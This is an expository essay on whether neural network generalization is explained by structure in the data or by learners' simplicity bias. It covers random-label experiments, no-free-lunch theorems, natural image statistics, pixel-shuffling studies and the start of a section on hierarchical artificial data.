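# World Structure and Learner Simplicity Bias as Explanations of Neural Network Generalization

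## What has to be explained, and the two explanations

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer derives a rule from training examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a known label, such as "dog". The target function is the true rule from inputs to labels, and the aim is to find a function that matches it on other inputs as well as those in the examples. Generalization means predicting correctly on new examples drawn from the same source as the training examples. To estimate it, practitioners keep some labelled examples out of training. The training error is the share of wrong answers on the training examples, and the test error is the share on the held-out examples.

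A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights and usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error on random batches of examples. Many networks in use are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples and can fit almost any labels. Training such a network often ends in interpolation, an exact fit to every training example.

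Statisticians long treated an exact fit to the data as a warning sign. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through all of them and still swing wildly in between, making its predictions there worthless. This is overfitting. Overparameterized networks would be expected to overfit badly, but they often fit the data exactly without this problem. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this benign interpolation. According to one family of explanations, the cause is the world, whose data have symmetries, local dependence and hierarchy. According to another, it is the learner, because networks tend to find simple functions among all those that fit the data.

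### The random-label experiment

The puzzle took its present form when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained ordinary image classifiers on images with random labels. They used CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They copied the training set and replaced every label in the copy with a random one, so one dog might be labelled "airplane" and another "ship". Then they trained the same networks on both versions with the same settings.

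Two of the networks were convolutional, which means that they apply the same small filter at every position in the image. Two were fully connected, with a separate weight from every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. On the true labels all four reached 100% accuracy on the training set. The rest of the results, in per cent, were these:

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
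|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With ten classes, random guessing scores 10%. So the Inception network, with about 33 weights per training image, fitted the true labels and the random labels equally well, but could predict the labels of new images only after training on the true ones. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor and required no retuning of the training.

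These runs used no regularizers, which are techniques that discourage complicated fits during training. Common ones are weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and data augmentation, which adds cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images. Using both raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but clearly not the source of most of its accuracy. Regularizers mattered more on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network scored 77.84% on test images with all of them and 59.80% with none. Augmentation alone recovered most of that difference, raising the score to 72.95%, and it does so by supplying true information about the world, for instance that a cropped image of a dog still shows a dog. Even 59.80% is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, and the same network also fitted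 random ImageNet labels with 95.20% accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced varying fractions of the CIFAR10 labels with random ones. The networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and test error rose steadily toward 90% as the fraction grew. Evidently, a network can memorize false labels and learn the remaining regularity in the same run. Random labels destroy the relation between image and label but leave the regularities within the images intact, and a network can learn from these too. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained first on random labels and then on new images with real labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second, because the main directions of variation in the weights had aligned with those in the images.

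### Why limits on capacity cannot account for the success

The classical theory of generalization rests on capacity, roughly the range of different labellings that a class of functions can produce. In its simplest form the argument is short. Take one function with a true error rate of ε. The chance that it gets m independent training examples all right is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A class of N functions offers N chances for such a fluke, so the probability that some function with an error rate above ε fits every example is at most N·e^(−εm). Call that probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that fits the training set has a true error rate of at most

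(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A perfect fit by a function from a small class therefore guarantees good prediction, whatever the target function may be.

There are 10^50,000 ways to assign ten labels to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10. If the network can produce all of them, ln N is at least 50,000 × 2.3, and the bound on the error rate is above 2.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. More refined measures of capacity don't help either. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is the average agreement between coin-flip labels and the function in the class that fits them best. This is close to what the experiment measured, and Zhang and colleagues expect Rademacher complexity to be near its maximum for these networks.

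Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label results also rule out the possibility that SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions a network can express. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021) calls the size of this reachable set the effective capacity. If it were small, training error would be a good guide to test error on every dataset. Random labels force test error up to chance, so training error would have to be high too. It was close to zero, which means SGD did reach functions that memorize the labels.

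Only the labels differed between the two runs. An explanation based only on the network, the training method and the number of examples would have to predict the same outcome for both, so it must be incomplete.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that any of this called for new theory. Older bounds exist that ignore the size of the class and look at the particular function that training found. Fix a code for writing functions down before seeing the data. If the function takes K bits in that code, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate exceeds its training error by at most

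√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With 50,000 examples, and ignoring the small δ term, a function of 10,000 bits has a true error rate at most about 26 percentage points above its training error. A function that stores 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits, which puts the bound above 1, so it guarantees nothing. This kind of theory therefore distinguishes the two runs, and Wilson seems right that the experiment refutes one family of bounds but not another. However, such a bound does not explain why a short function fits photographs of dogs and ships, or why SGD finds it rather than a longer one.

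### The two explanations in their strongest form

A network that fits all 50,000 training images could in principle label the 10,000 test images in any of 10^10,000 ways, and the training images do not determine which. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one function rather than others that fit the data equally well. This bias can be a hard restriction, as when a convolutional network cannot use different filters in different places, or a soft preference that rules nothing out. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward functions that are simple by some stated measure.

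The case for the data starts with a gap in classical theory, which places no restriction on the source of the data and so has to allow for sources that make learning impossible (Batterman and Woodward 2025, *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*). Photographs, however, have specific regularities. Brightness changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, the same statistics recur at different magnifications, and few pictures are halfway between a cat and a dog. Batterman and Woodward accept that SGD may favour smooth functions, but they deny that this explains anything by itself, because one still has to ask why smooth functions predict well, and the answer lies in the images. On this view, an inductive bias at most helps because it happens to fit the data. The view also implies that the same networks may fail on data without these features, which can be tested.

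The case for the learner starts from a point that Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) stress in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*: the overwhelming majority of functions with zero training error predict badly. A learner with no bias, which picks at random among all the labellings that fit the training set, would score 10% on the CIFAR10 test images. Structure in the data would not help it, because it gives that structure no weight. Networks score far above 10%, so something in them must bias them towards the small fraction of functions that predict well. Mingard and colleagues argue that this is a bias towards simple functions, already present in networks with random weights and strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions. In their account, the bias helps because the data are structured too.

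Researchers also disagree about which part of the learner produces the preference for simplicity. In linear models, SGD can produce it. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Each SGD step adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits every label, and it is the solution with the smallest norm, that is, the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues, who give this derivation, also found that a solution that is simpler in this sense doesn't always predict better. They fitted a model of this family to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, once on raw pixels and once on images processed by a fixed filter. The filter raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error, from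 1.2% to 0.6%.

In deep networks, the architecture may account for much of the generalization that SGD accounts for in the linear case. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compares SGD with random sampling of weights that fit the training set, using three architectures and two datasets. SGD's advantage was generally largest with few training examples and shrank as the training set grew, until the architecture alone was largely enough for good generalization.

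### No free lunch, in two bits

A theorem from the 1990s shows why neither explanation is enough on its own. A two-bit example illustrates the idea. There are four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11) and 16 functions that label each one 0 or 1. Six of these functions depend on at most one bit: always 0, always 1, the first bit, the second bit, and the reverse of each bit. A learner trains on the labels of 00, 01 and 10, then has to predict the label of 11.

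The one-bit learner chooses a function that depends on at most one input bit whenever one fits the data, and the reverse learner avoids those functions whenever it can. Both answer 0 when neither preference determines the answer. The six functions that depend on at most one bit are in italics in the table.

| Labels of 00, 01, 10 | Target if 11 has label 0 | Target if 11 has label 1 | One-bit learner | Reverse learner |
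|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | *always 0* | 1 only for 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 only for 10 | *first bit* | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 only for 01 | *second bit* | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | *reverse of second bit* | 0 only for 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | *reverse of first bit* | 0 only for 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 only for 11 | *always 1* | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 if the bits differ | 0 only for 00 | 0 | 0 |
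| 1, 0, 0 | 1 only for 00 | 1 if the bits agree | 0 | 0 |

The one-bit learner is right on all 6 simple targets and on 2 of the other 10. The reverse learner is right on none of the 6 and on 8 of the 10. Both score 8 out of 16, as any rule would, because each row holds two targets that agree on all the training data, and any answer is right for exactly one of them.

David Wolpert proved the general version in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents the result for two-way classification, where every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on unseen inputs when averaged uniformly over all possible learning situations. Practitioners often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each on examples held out of its training and keeping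 the best. The perverse method of keeping the worst does equally well on the uniform average.

How much this matters depends on whether all 16 functions should be weighted equally. Equal weighting assumes that the labels already seen carry no information about the next one, which makes learning impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept that assumption. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need it: for any rule that maps data alone to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such rule does well. Such a learner therefore needs an inductive bias, and any bias it has will make it do badly in some situations.

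Wolpert does not claim that the world is uniform either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he calls the uniform average a tool and emphasizes a formula in which expected performance is an inner product. For each target function, a factor describing the learner is multiplied by the probability of that target in the world, and the products are summed. In the two-bit case, suppose the target is one of the six simple functions with probability p and one of the other ten with probability 1 − p, with all functions in the same group equally likely. The one-bit learner is then right with probability p + 0.2(1 − p), and the reverse learner with probability 0.8(1 − p). At p = 0.9, these probabilities are 92% and 8%. They are equal at p = 3/8, the share of simple functions among the sixteen.

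At p = 0.1 the one-bit learner gets 28% and its opposite gets 72%. This world is also far from uniform, but a preference for simple functions does harm in it. This is why Wolpert warned that the non-uniformity of the real world is not by itself a reason to prefer any algorithm. Generalization depends on how much a learner's inductive bias favours the functions that are true of the data.

Some researchers have looked for a bias that would work on almost every problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a universal preference for compressible solutions. They reason that every problem of interest has structure, and that structure makes it compressible. Wolpert replies that this assumes a particular distribution over problems. He is right that the argument depends on this assumption, but whether the assumption is a good one depends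 on what the world is like, and examining that requires a measure of compressibility.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its proxies

The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the sequence itself. For supervised learning, the relevant version is the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels given the inputs.

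Simple objects are rare because there are few short programs. Of all strings of n bits, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) have a complexity of n − k or less, so fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use this to restate the no-free-lunch theorem: labels drawn uniformly at random are almost always incompressible, and no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on an incompressible set with enough examples. Real labels, however, can often be compressed using a trained network. A label to which the network gives probability q takes only about log₂(1/q) bits to encode, so the encoding is short if the network assigns high probability to the right labels. Even after Goldblum and colleagues added the size of the compressed network, the total was well below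 the number of bits needed to list the labels one by one, for CIFAR10 and for most of the tabular datasets they tried.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, although changing the language shifts it by at most a constant, which matters little for long objects. Sterkenburg and colleagues base part of a philosophical critique of simplicity explanations on this dependence. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Finding a short description proves that the complexity is at most that long, but one cannot in general prove that no shorter description exists.

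Experimenters therefore use proxies. Mingard and colleagues write a function's outputs as a string of bits and apply a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is related to the methods used in common file compressors and gives low values to strings with many repeated patterns. Wilson uses the file size of a compressed network as an upper limit on the complexity of the function. Such proxies miss some kinds of order. For example, a short program can generate the binary digits of π, but a file compressor can't shorten them. Other measures, such as a small norm or smoothness, don't estimate Kolmogorov complexity. Different measures can rank the same two functions in opposite orders, so a claim that networks are biased toward simple functions has no definite meaning without a specified measure.

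### How to read the experiments

To separate the two explanations, researchers vary either the data or the learner while holding the other fixed. The CIFAR10 results contain one comparison of each kind. Randomizing the labels while keeping the Inception network lowers test accuracy from 85.75% to 9.78%. Replacing Inception with a fully connected network of about the same size, while keeping the photographs and their true labels, lowers it from 85.75% to 52.39%, although both networks fit the training set perfectly.

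The effect of a change in the data depends on the learner, so subtracting these figures can't show that the data deserves the larger share of the credit. In the two-bit example, moving from simple targets to the others makes the one-bit learner do 80 percentage points worse and the reverse learner 80 points better. The same dependence appears when one fixed shuffle is applied to the pixels of every image. The shuffle loses no information, and a fully connected network with random starting weights does equally well on average, because its design doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network relies on neighbouring pixels being related, so the shuffle destroys structure that it uses. An experiment can reveal this kind of dependence only if it varies both the data and the learner.

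It also matters which kind of success an experiment tries to explain. Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why overparameterized networks generalize at all and how to improve a network that already generalizes. On CIFAR10, the first question is about the gain in accuracy from 10% with random guessing to 52% with a plain fully connected network, and the second is about the further gain to Inception's 86%. A general preference for simple functions might explain the first gain, while architectural features that suit photographs in particular might explain the second.

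## Photographs and the statistics that networks learn from them

The most detailed argument that the structure of the data explains generalization concerns image classification. Batterman and Woodward, both philosophers of science, argue that photographs have unusual statistics, rich enough to distinguish one class of image from another, and that networks learn these statistics during training. The statistics are well established from measurements that physicists made in the 1990s, but how networks come to use them is much less clear.

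### A scaling law for photographs

Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, analysed 70 photographs of woods in New Jersey, 45 with a view 15 degrees wide and 25 with a view 3 degrees wide. They put the camera at random points along a path and turned it until no nearby object was in the frame. They defined the contrast of each of the 256 × 256 pixels as the logarithm of its brightness minus the average logarithm for the picture.

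Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark. A wave's spatial frequency, k, is its number of cycles per degree of visual angle, which is low for the outline of a tree trunk and high for the texture of leaves. The power spectrum S(k) measures how strongly the pictures vary at each frequency. Ruderman and Bialek found that it follows a power law,

S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19 ± 0.01,

where A is a constant that sets the overall contrast. The law held while the frequency rose about 300-fold.

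If neighbouring pixels were unrelated, S(k) would be the same at all frequencies. Here, each doubling of the frequency divides the power by 2^1.81, or about 3.5, whatever the starting frequency, so zooming in or out leaves the spectrum's form unchanged. This scale invariance holds for the collection of pictures, not for each picture separately. Ruderman and Bialek find it unsurprising, because the pictures contain objects at all distances and no angular size should stand out. In his later review, *The statistics of natural images* (1994), Ruderman called it perhaps the most notable property of natural images.

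The power spectrum depends only on pairs of pixels, so Ruderman and Bialek also ran a test that can reveal more. They averaged the contrast over blocks of N × N pixels, for N = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which has much the same effect as zooming out. After they rescaled the six histograms of block averages to the same spread, the histograms coincided. Very bright and very dark values were far more common in them than in a Gaussian distribution. If pixels were independent, the central limit theorem implies that averages over the largest blocks, which contain 1,024 pixels each, should be close to Gaussian. They were not, so the pixels must depend on one another over long distances.

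The evidence for non-Gaussian structure comes from the histograms, not from the value of η, because Gaussian images can have any power spectrum, including this one. Batterman and Woodward mistakenly treat the value of η as a sign of non-Gaussian structure too.

The scaling law is robust. Batterman and Woodward describe a test in which Ruderman turned every pixel pure white or pure black, depending on whether its contrast was above or below zero. This removed all shades of grey, but η only rose from 0.19 to 0.20. Pictures of quite different environments also show scaling, although η varies between collections.

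The image datasets that researchers use to train networks have a related regularity. Levi and Oz computed the principal components of several such datasets. These components are the independent directions in which the images vary, ranked from most variance to least. Leaving aside the largest and smallest, the variance of the i-th component falls as i^(−1−α), and α was at most 1/2 for every real dataset. Uncorrelated Gaussian noise shows no such decline, but Levi and Oz also generated *correlated* Gaussian data, which obey the same law. The law therefore doesn't support the inference Batterman and Woodward draw from it, that classifying the images requires statistics beyond means and covariances.

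### How objects produce the scaling

Ruderman explained the law in 1997 with a model in which pictures consist of overlapping objects. Imagine dropping thin cardboard cut-outs on the ground at random places, each in a random shade of grey, so that later ones partly cover earlier ones. Pick two points a distance x apart. Do they show the same cut-out? To find out, go down through the pile and ignore every cut-out that covers neither point. The next one covers either both points, which then show the same object, or only one of them, and then the other point must show something further down. If p₂(x) is the probability that a cut-out covers both points and p₁(x) the probability that it covers exactly one, the probability that the points show the same object is

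P_same(x) = p₂(x) / (p₁(x) + p₂(x)).

Points on the same cut-out share a shade, and points on different cut-outs have unrelated shades. The correlation between two points is therefore proportional to P_same(x), and it follows a power law if P_same(x) does. Ruderman showed that P_same(x) follows a power law when the distribution of the objects' apparent sizes does. In a real scene, an object's apparent size depends on its actual size and its distance. The model thus explains the statistics of photographs by the sizes and distances of objects, although it assumes that apparent sizes follow a power law.

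Other researchers had attributed the scaling to sharp edges, each of which has a spectrum of 1/k². In an earlier version of their paper, Batterman and Woodward instead agree with Ruderman that the scaling depends on how often two points a given distance apart lie on the same object, and that this also makes the exponent differ from 2. The model also reproduces, at every magnification, the mixture of smooth areas and abrupt edges that they consider important for learning.

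Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue more broadly from physics that the functions scientists care about tend to be simple polynomials with symmetries and local interactions. They say these are a tiny fraction of all functions, so networks of practical size can approximate them. Batterman and Woodward reply that this doesn't explain why networks succeed at recognizing images, where the functions are probably complicated and the question is how networks find them.

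### From pairs of pixels to triples

Statistics about pairs of pixels help determine whether two pixels belong to the same object. Batterman and Woodward argue that telling whether the object is a dog or a cat takes correlations among three or more pixels. They compare this to a problem in materials science. A block might consist of equal parts of two materials in alternating layers, with heat conductivities of 1 and 100. Its overall conductivity would be 50.5 along the layers and about 2 across them. The proportions are the same in both directions, so predicting the conductivity also requires knowing how the materials are arranged. Physicists describe such arrangements with correlations among N points, and Batterman and Woodward propose that image classifiers do something similar when they go from pixels to a label such as "dog".

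As a first test, they worked with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch on the MNIST handwritten digits. They made every pixel black or white. For each digit and each possible shift, they computed how often two pixels separated by that shift are both white. Then they added a third pixel, at a fixed offset of (4, 8) from the first, and computed how often all three are white. The plots for different digits, such as 4 and 7, differ more clearly with three pixels than with two.

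An image and its upside-down copy have identical two-pixel statistics. Turning the image upside down reverses every shift, but a pair of white pixels separated by some shift is also a pair separated by the reverse shift. A 6 turned upside down looks much like a 9, so it is very hard to tell the two digits apart from their two-pixel statistics. A third pixel can help because three-pixel statistics can change when an image is turned upside down.

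The MNIST result is only a comparison of plots, without a classification accuracy, and the expectation that photographs behave similarly is untested. The comparison also averages over all positions in the image, which discards a lot of information that a classifier could use, such as the mean and covariance of pixels near the top of the picture.

### Which statistics networks learn first

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) give evidence that networks use such statistics. They trained networks on imitations of the CIFAR10 training set, which they call clones, and tested the networks on real CIFAR10 photographs. For the crudest clone in the main comparison, they drew the images of each class from a Gaussian distribution with that class's mean and covariance, so nothing beyond pairwise statistics remained.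 They made a more realistic clone with ten image-generating networks, one per class. The most realistic clone, cifar5m, consists of images from a diffusion model, a more advanced kind of image generator, labelled by an existing classifier.

A standard convolutional network, ResNet18, started from the same weights each time. At first it made no difference to test accuracy whether the network trained on a clone or on the real photographs. The results then diverged, later for the more realistic clones:

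| Training images | Steps during which test accuracy matched that of training on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, with each class's mean and covariance | about 50 |
| Ten generating networks, one per class | about 1,000 |
| cifar5m | about 2,000 |

Refinetti and colleagues conclude that networks first use means and covariances to tell classes apart, and use higher-order statistics only later. They call this a distributional simplicity bias. "Simplicity" here refers to which statistics of the data affect the network, rather than to the function the network computes.

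They show how such an order can arise in a single artificial neuron, which outputs a function of one weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron is trained to separate points in one rectangle from points in another. One can write the average change in each weight as a series in powers of the weighted sum. The first term depends only on the difference between the class means. The second involves products of two inputs, which bring in covariances. In this task, the first non-Gaussian information appears two terms later, with products of four inputs. During training, the neuron's boundary between the classes rotates in the same order, first towards the line that the means alone would give, then towards the best line for means and covariances, and finally towards the line that separates the rectangles perfectly. The boundary stays straight throughout, so the function does not become more complex even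 as it comes to depend on more complex statistics.

The two kinds of simplicity can also occur together. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that SGD begins with an essentially linear classifier and makes it more complex during training, but leaves open which measure of complexity is right. Refinetti and colleagues note that neither bias directly implies the other.

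The order in which the clones diverged does not depend on convolution. It also appeared in a two-layer fully connected network and in a small vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and learns how to combine information from all of them. A ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet showed the same order, so random starting weights do not seem to cause it. The architecture did affect which statistics were useful. The fully connected network eventually did better after training on the Gaussian clone than on the images from the ten generators, while LeNet, a small convolutional network, did better with the generated images.

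These results concern the beginning of training. With 128 images per step and 200 passes through the data, a full run takes about 78,000 steps, so even the best match covers less than 3% of it. Ideally, each clone would also add exactly one order of statistics, but this is impossible beyond the second order, because Gaussians have no higher-order structure and every other distribution has structure at infinitely many orders. The experiment therefore supports a progression from Gaussian to richer statistics better than it supports a progression through the orders one by one. It also covers only one dataset.

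Batterman and Woodward see further support in work by Martin and Mahoney, who examined the weights of many networks. At the start of training, the weight matrices have the spectra that theory predicts for random matrices. By the end, they have heavy-tailed spectra, which indicate strong correlations. Batterman and Woodward interpret this as the weights taking on the correlations in the images. The resemblance suggests a link, but establishing it would require changing the correlations in the data and checking whether the correlations in the weights change too.

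### Shuffling the pixels

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, measured how much a fixed shuffle of the pixels costs each kind of network. He trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on the original and the shuffled images. The test accuracies, in per cent, were these:

| Dataset | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
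|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

On CIFAR10, the convolutional network beat the fully connected one by almost 30 percentage points before the shuffle. The shuffle lowered its accuracy by more than 31 points, leaving it slightly behind the fully connected network.

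The fully connected result follows from a symmetry of the training method that Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) analyse in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* Each unit in the first layer has one weight for every pixel. If the pixels are shuffled and the weights are rearranged to match, each unit computes the same sum. The starting weights are independent random draws from one distribution, so the rearranged weights are as likely as the original ones. Each training step changes a weight according to the values of its own pixel and an error signal that doesn't depend on the pixel's position, so the weights still match their pixels after the step. A network trained on shuffled images therefore makes the same predictions as one trained on the originals, apart from differences due to the random starting weights. Li and colleagues call a training method with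 this property equivariant. For ordinary SGD with Gaussian starting weights, this property also holds for rotations, which mix the values of different pixels.

A convolutional network lacks this symmetry. The filters in Ivan's network cover 3 × 3 pixels. In a photograph, the nine pixels under a filter usually belong to the same object or to an edge between two objects, and an edge looks much the same wherever it occurs. After the shuffle, the nine pixels come from unrelated places in the photograph, and those places are different for each position of the filter, so no single filter is useful everywhere.

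Ivan also tried milder changes. Cutting each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffling the intact pieces was enough to reduce accuracy considerably. When he swapped pixels only within a limited distance, accuracy fell quickly as the distance grew. Filters with gaps between their pixels, which cover a wider area, raised accuracy on fully shuffled photographs to 62%. Even the ordinary convolutional network remained far above chance on these, and it still confused cats with dogs more than any other pair. Shuffling preserved the differences between classes but removed much of what the filters could use.

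The shuffle hardly changes the Kolmogorov complexity of the task. A CIFAR10 image has 1,024 pixel positions, and a single list of where each one went, which takes about 8,800 bits, covers the whole dataset. The shortest program that labels the images can therefore grow by little more than that, whereas storing random labels for the training set takes 166,000 bits. A general preference for short programs would be almost unaffected by so small a change, so it cannot explain why the convolutional network does worse on shuffled images. The network is biased towards a narrower kind of simplicity, that of functions built from small patterns that can occur anywhere in the image.

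The result also narrows down which statistics of photographs matter for which network. A fixed shuffle does not change the variances of the principal components, so Levi and Oz's power law also holds for shuffled photographs. But the shuffle destroys the relation between statistical dependence and distance, including Ruderman and Bialek's scaling law. The fully connected network evidently gains nothing from having related pixels close together.

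### Built-in and learned locality

A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one, because training could in principle set the unneeded weights to zero and make the others equal. Li and colleagues prove that standard training may need far more examples to find such a solution. For example, suppose each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Because of the symmetry under rotations, the predictions of a fully connected network trained with SGD depend only on the inner products between the new input and the training inputs. If the nonzero number is in a position that never occurred in training, all these products are zero whatever its sign, so the prediction is no better than chance. After d/2 examples, at least half the positions are still new, so the expected error is at least 25%. A convolutional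 network that applies one weight everywhere and adds up the results needs only one example, because it only has to learn the sign of that weight.

Their main theorem gives a larger gap. The inputs are d independent Gaussian random numbers, and the label records whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. Fully connected networks of any depth and width, trained with any of the usual forms of SGD, need a number of examples that grows as d², while a suitable convolutional network needs only a constant number. Because the inputs are pure noise, the convolutional advantage comes entirely from the target function, which treats all positions within each half alike. They found the same advantage in experiments on CIFAR10 photographs labelled by which of two colour channels was stronger.

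Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, reaches a related conclusion for extremely wide convolutional networks. In general, the number of examples needed to learn a function grows very rapidly with the number of input variables. These networks avoid that growth if the target function is local, meaning that it depends on small neighbourhoods of the input. The relevant structure in the data therefore includes the rule that produces the labels as well as the appearance of the images.

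A network without built-in locality can also learn it from data. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) describes fully connected networks whose units learned to respond to small patches that together covered the whole input. The patches matched the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. Experiments with artificial images showed that non-Gaussian local structure triggered this specialization. These findings are consistent with the shuffling results, because the same training on shuffled images would produce the same filters with their pixels scattered across the picture.

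A network without built-in locality needs more data, but with enough data it can match or beat one that has it. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2021) introduced the vision transformer, which did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images but better after training on about 300 million. Vision transformers still have a little built-in locality, because they divide the image into patches of neighbouring pixels, whereas plain fully connected networks have none. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann et al., 2023) brought fully connected networks above 90% accuracy on CIFAR10 by first training them on a much larger collection of photographs, although they remained far behind convolutional networks on ImageNet. For these tasks, built-in locality mostly reduces the number of examples needed, and a network can learn from the data much of what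 a designer would otherwise build in.

### Do low-norm solutions suit smooth images?

Batterman and Woodward accept that the statistics of images do not explain why networks should exploit this structure. They conjecture that SGD works well on images because the smoothness of the functions it tends to select matches the smoothness of images. These functions have a low norm and change little over small distances, just as brightness changes little over small distances within an object.

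The two kinds of smoothness are properties of different things, and neither implies the other. Brightness in a photograph changes little between nearby positions, while a low-norm classifier's output changes little when the pixel values change a little. Shuffled photographs have no spatial smoothness, so if the conjecture were right, networks trained on them should do worse. The convolutional network did, but the fully connected one did as well as it did on the originals. Spatial smoothness therefore can't be what makes the fully connected network's bias suit photographs.

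A modified version of the conjecture fits the evidence better. In a linear model, a solution with small weights can produce large differences in output only along directions in which the inputs vary a lot. The smallest-norm solution therefore relies mainly on the leading principal components. In photographs these carry most of the variance, as Levi and Oz's law describes, and a shuffle changes neither the variances nor the norm of the solution. Such a bias would help whenever the classes differ mostly along the leading components, which depends on the labels as well as the images. The random-label experiment shows that this condition can fail even when the photographs keep all their usual statistics.

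A referee raised a different objection, that if SGD is biased toward low-norm functions, one could describe this as a restriction on the functions the network can effectively use, and the explanation would again lie with the learner. Batterman and Woodward answer that this description doesn't affect their point. The same network, with the same bias, generalizes from true labels and not from random ones, presumably because fitting random labels requires functions of much higher norm. They add that some helpful features of the data, such as the rarity of pictures that could be either a cat or a dog, do not translate into restrictions on functions. The reply shows that the data matter, but not that the learner matters less, because one can also hold the photographs fixed and change the network, as Ivan did.

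Batterman and Woodward conclude more generally that no ranking of hypotheses by simplicity is right for all data, and that a preference for simple functions helps only when "simple" encodes facts about the domain. Their main example is tabular data, which lacks the smoothness and local correlations of images. Neural networks often do worse than other methods on such data. Ivan's results give an example that uses only photographs. On CIFAR10, the convolutional network's preferences raise accuracy by about 30 percentage points when the pixels are in their usual places, but lower it slightly when they are not.

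## Artificial data with a known hierarchy

Besides having related neighbouring pixels, photographs seem to have hierarchical compositionality, meaning that wholes are built from parts that are themselves built from smaller parts. Edges form eyes and ears, eyes and ears form heads, and heads and limbs form dogs. Researchers often credit this structure for the success of deep networks, which have many layers. The idea is hard to test on photographs, because nobody knows the exact rules by which parts make up a dog, and nobody can remove the hierarchy while leaving everything else in place. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, therefore invented artificial data and set its rules themselves.

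### The Random Hierarchy Model

The Random Hierarchy Model generates each example from its label. It has n_c classes and L levels of symbols, with v different symbols at each level. To make an example, one picks a class at random and replaces it with s symbols from the highest level, then replaces each of these with s symbols from the next level down, and so on. After L rounds, this produces a string of s^L visible symbols. The learner receives only this string and its class.

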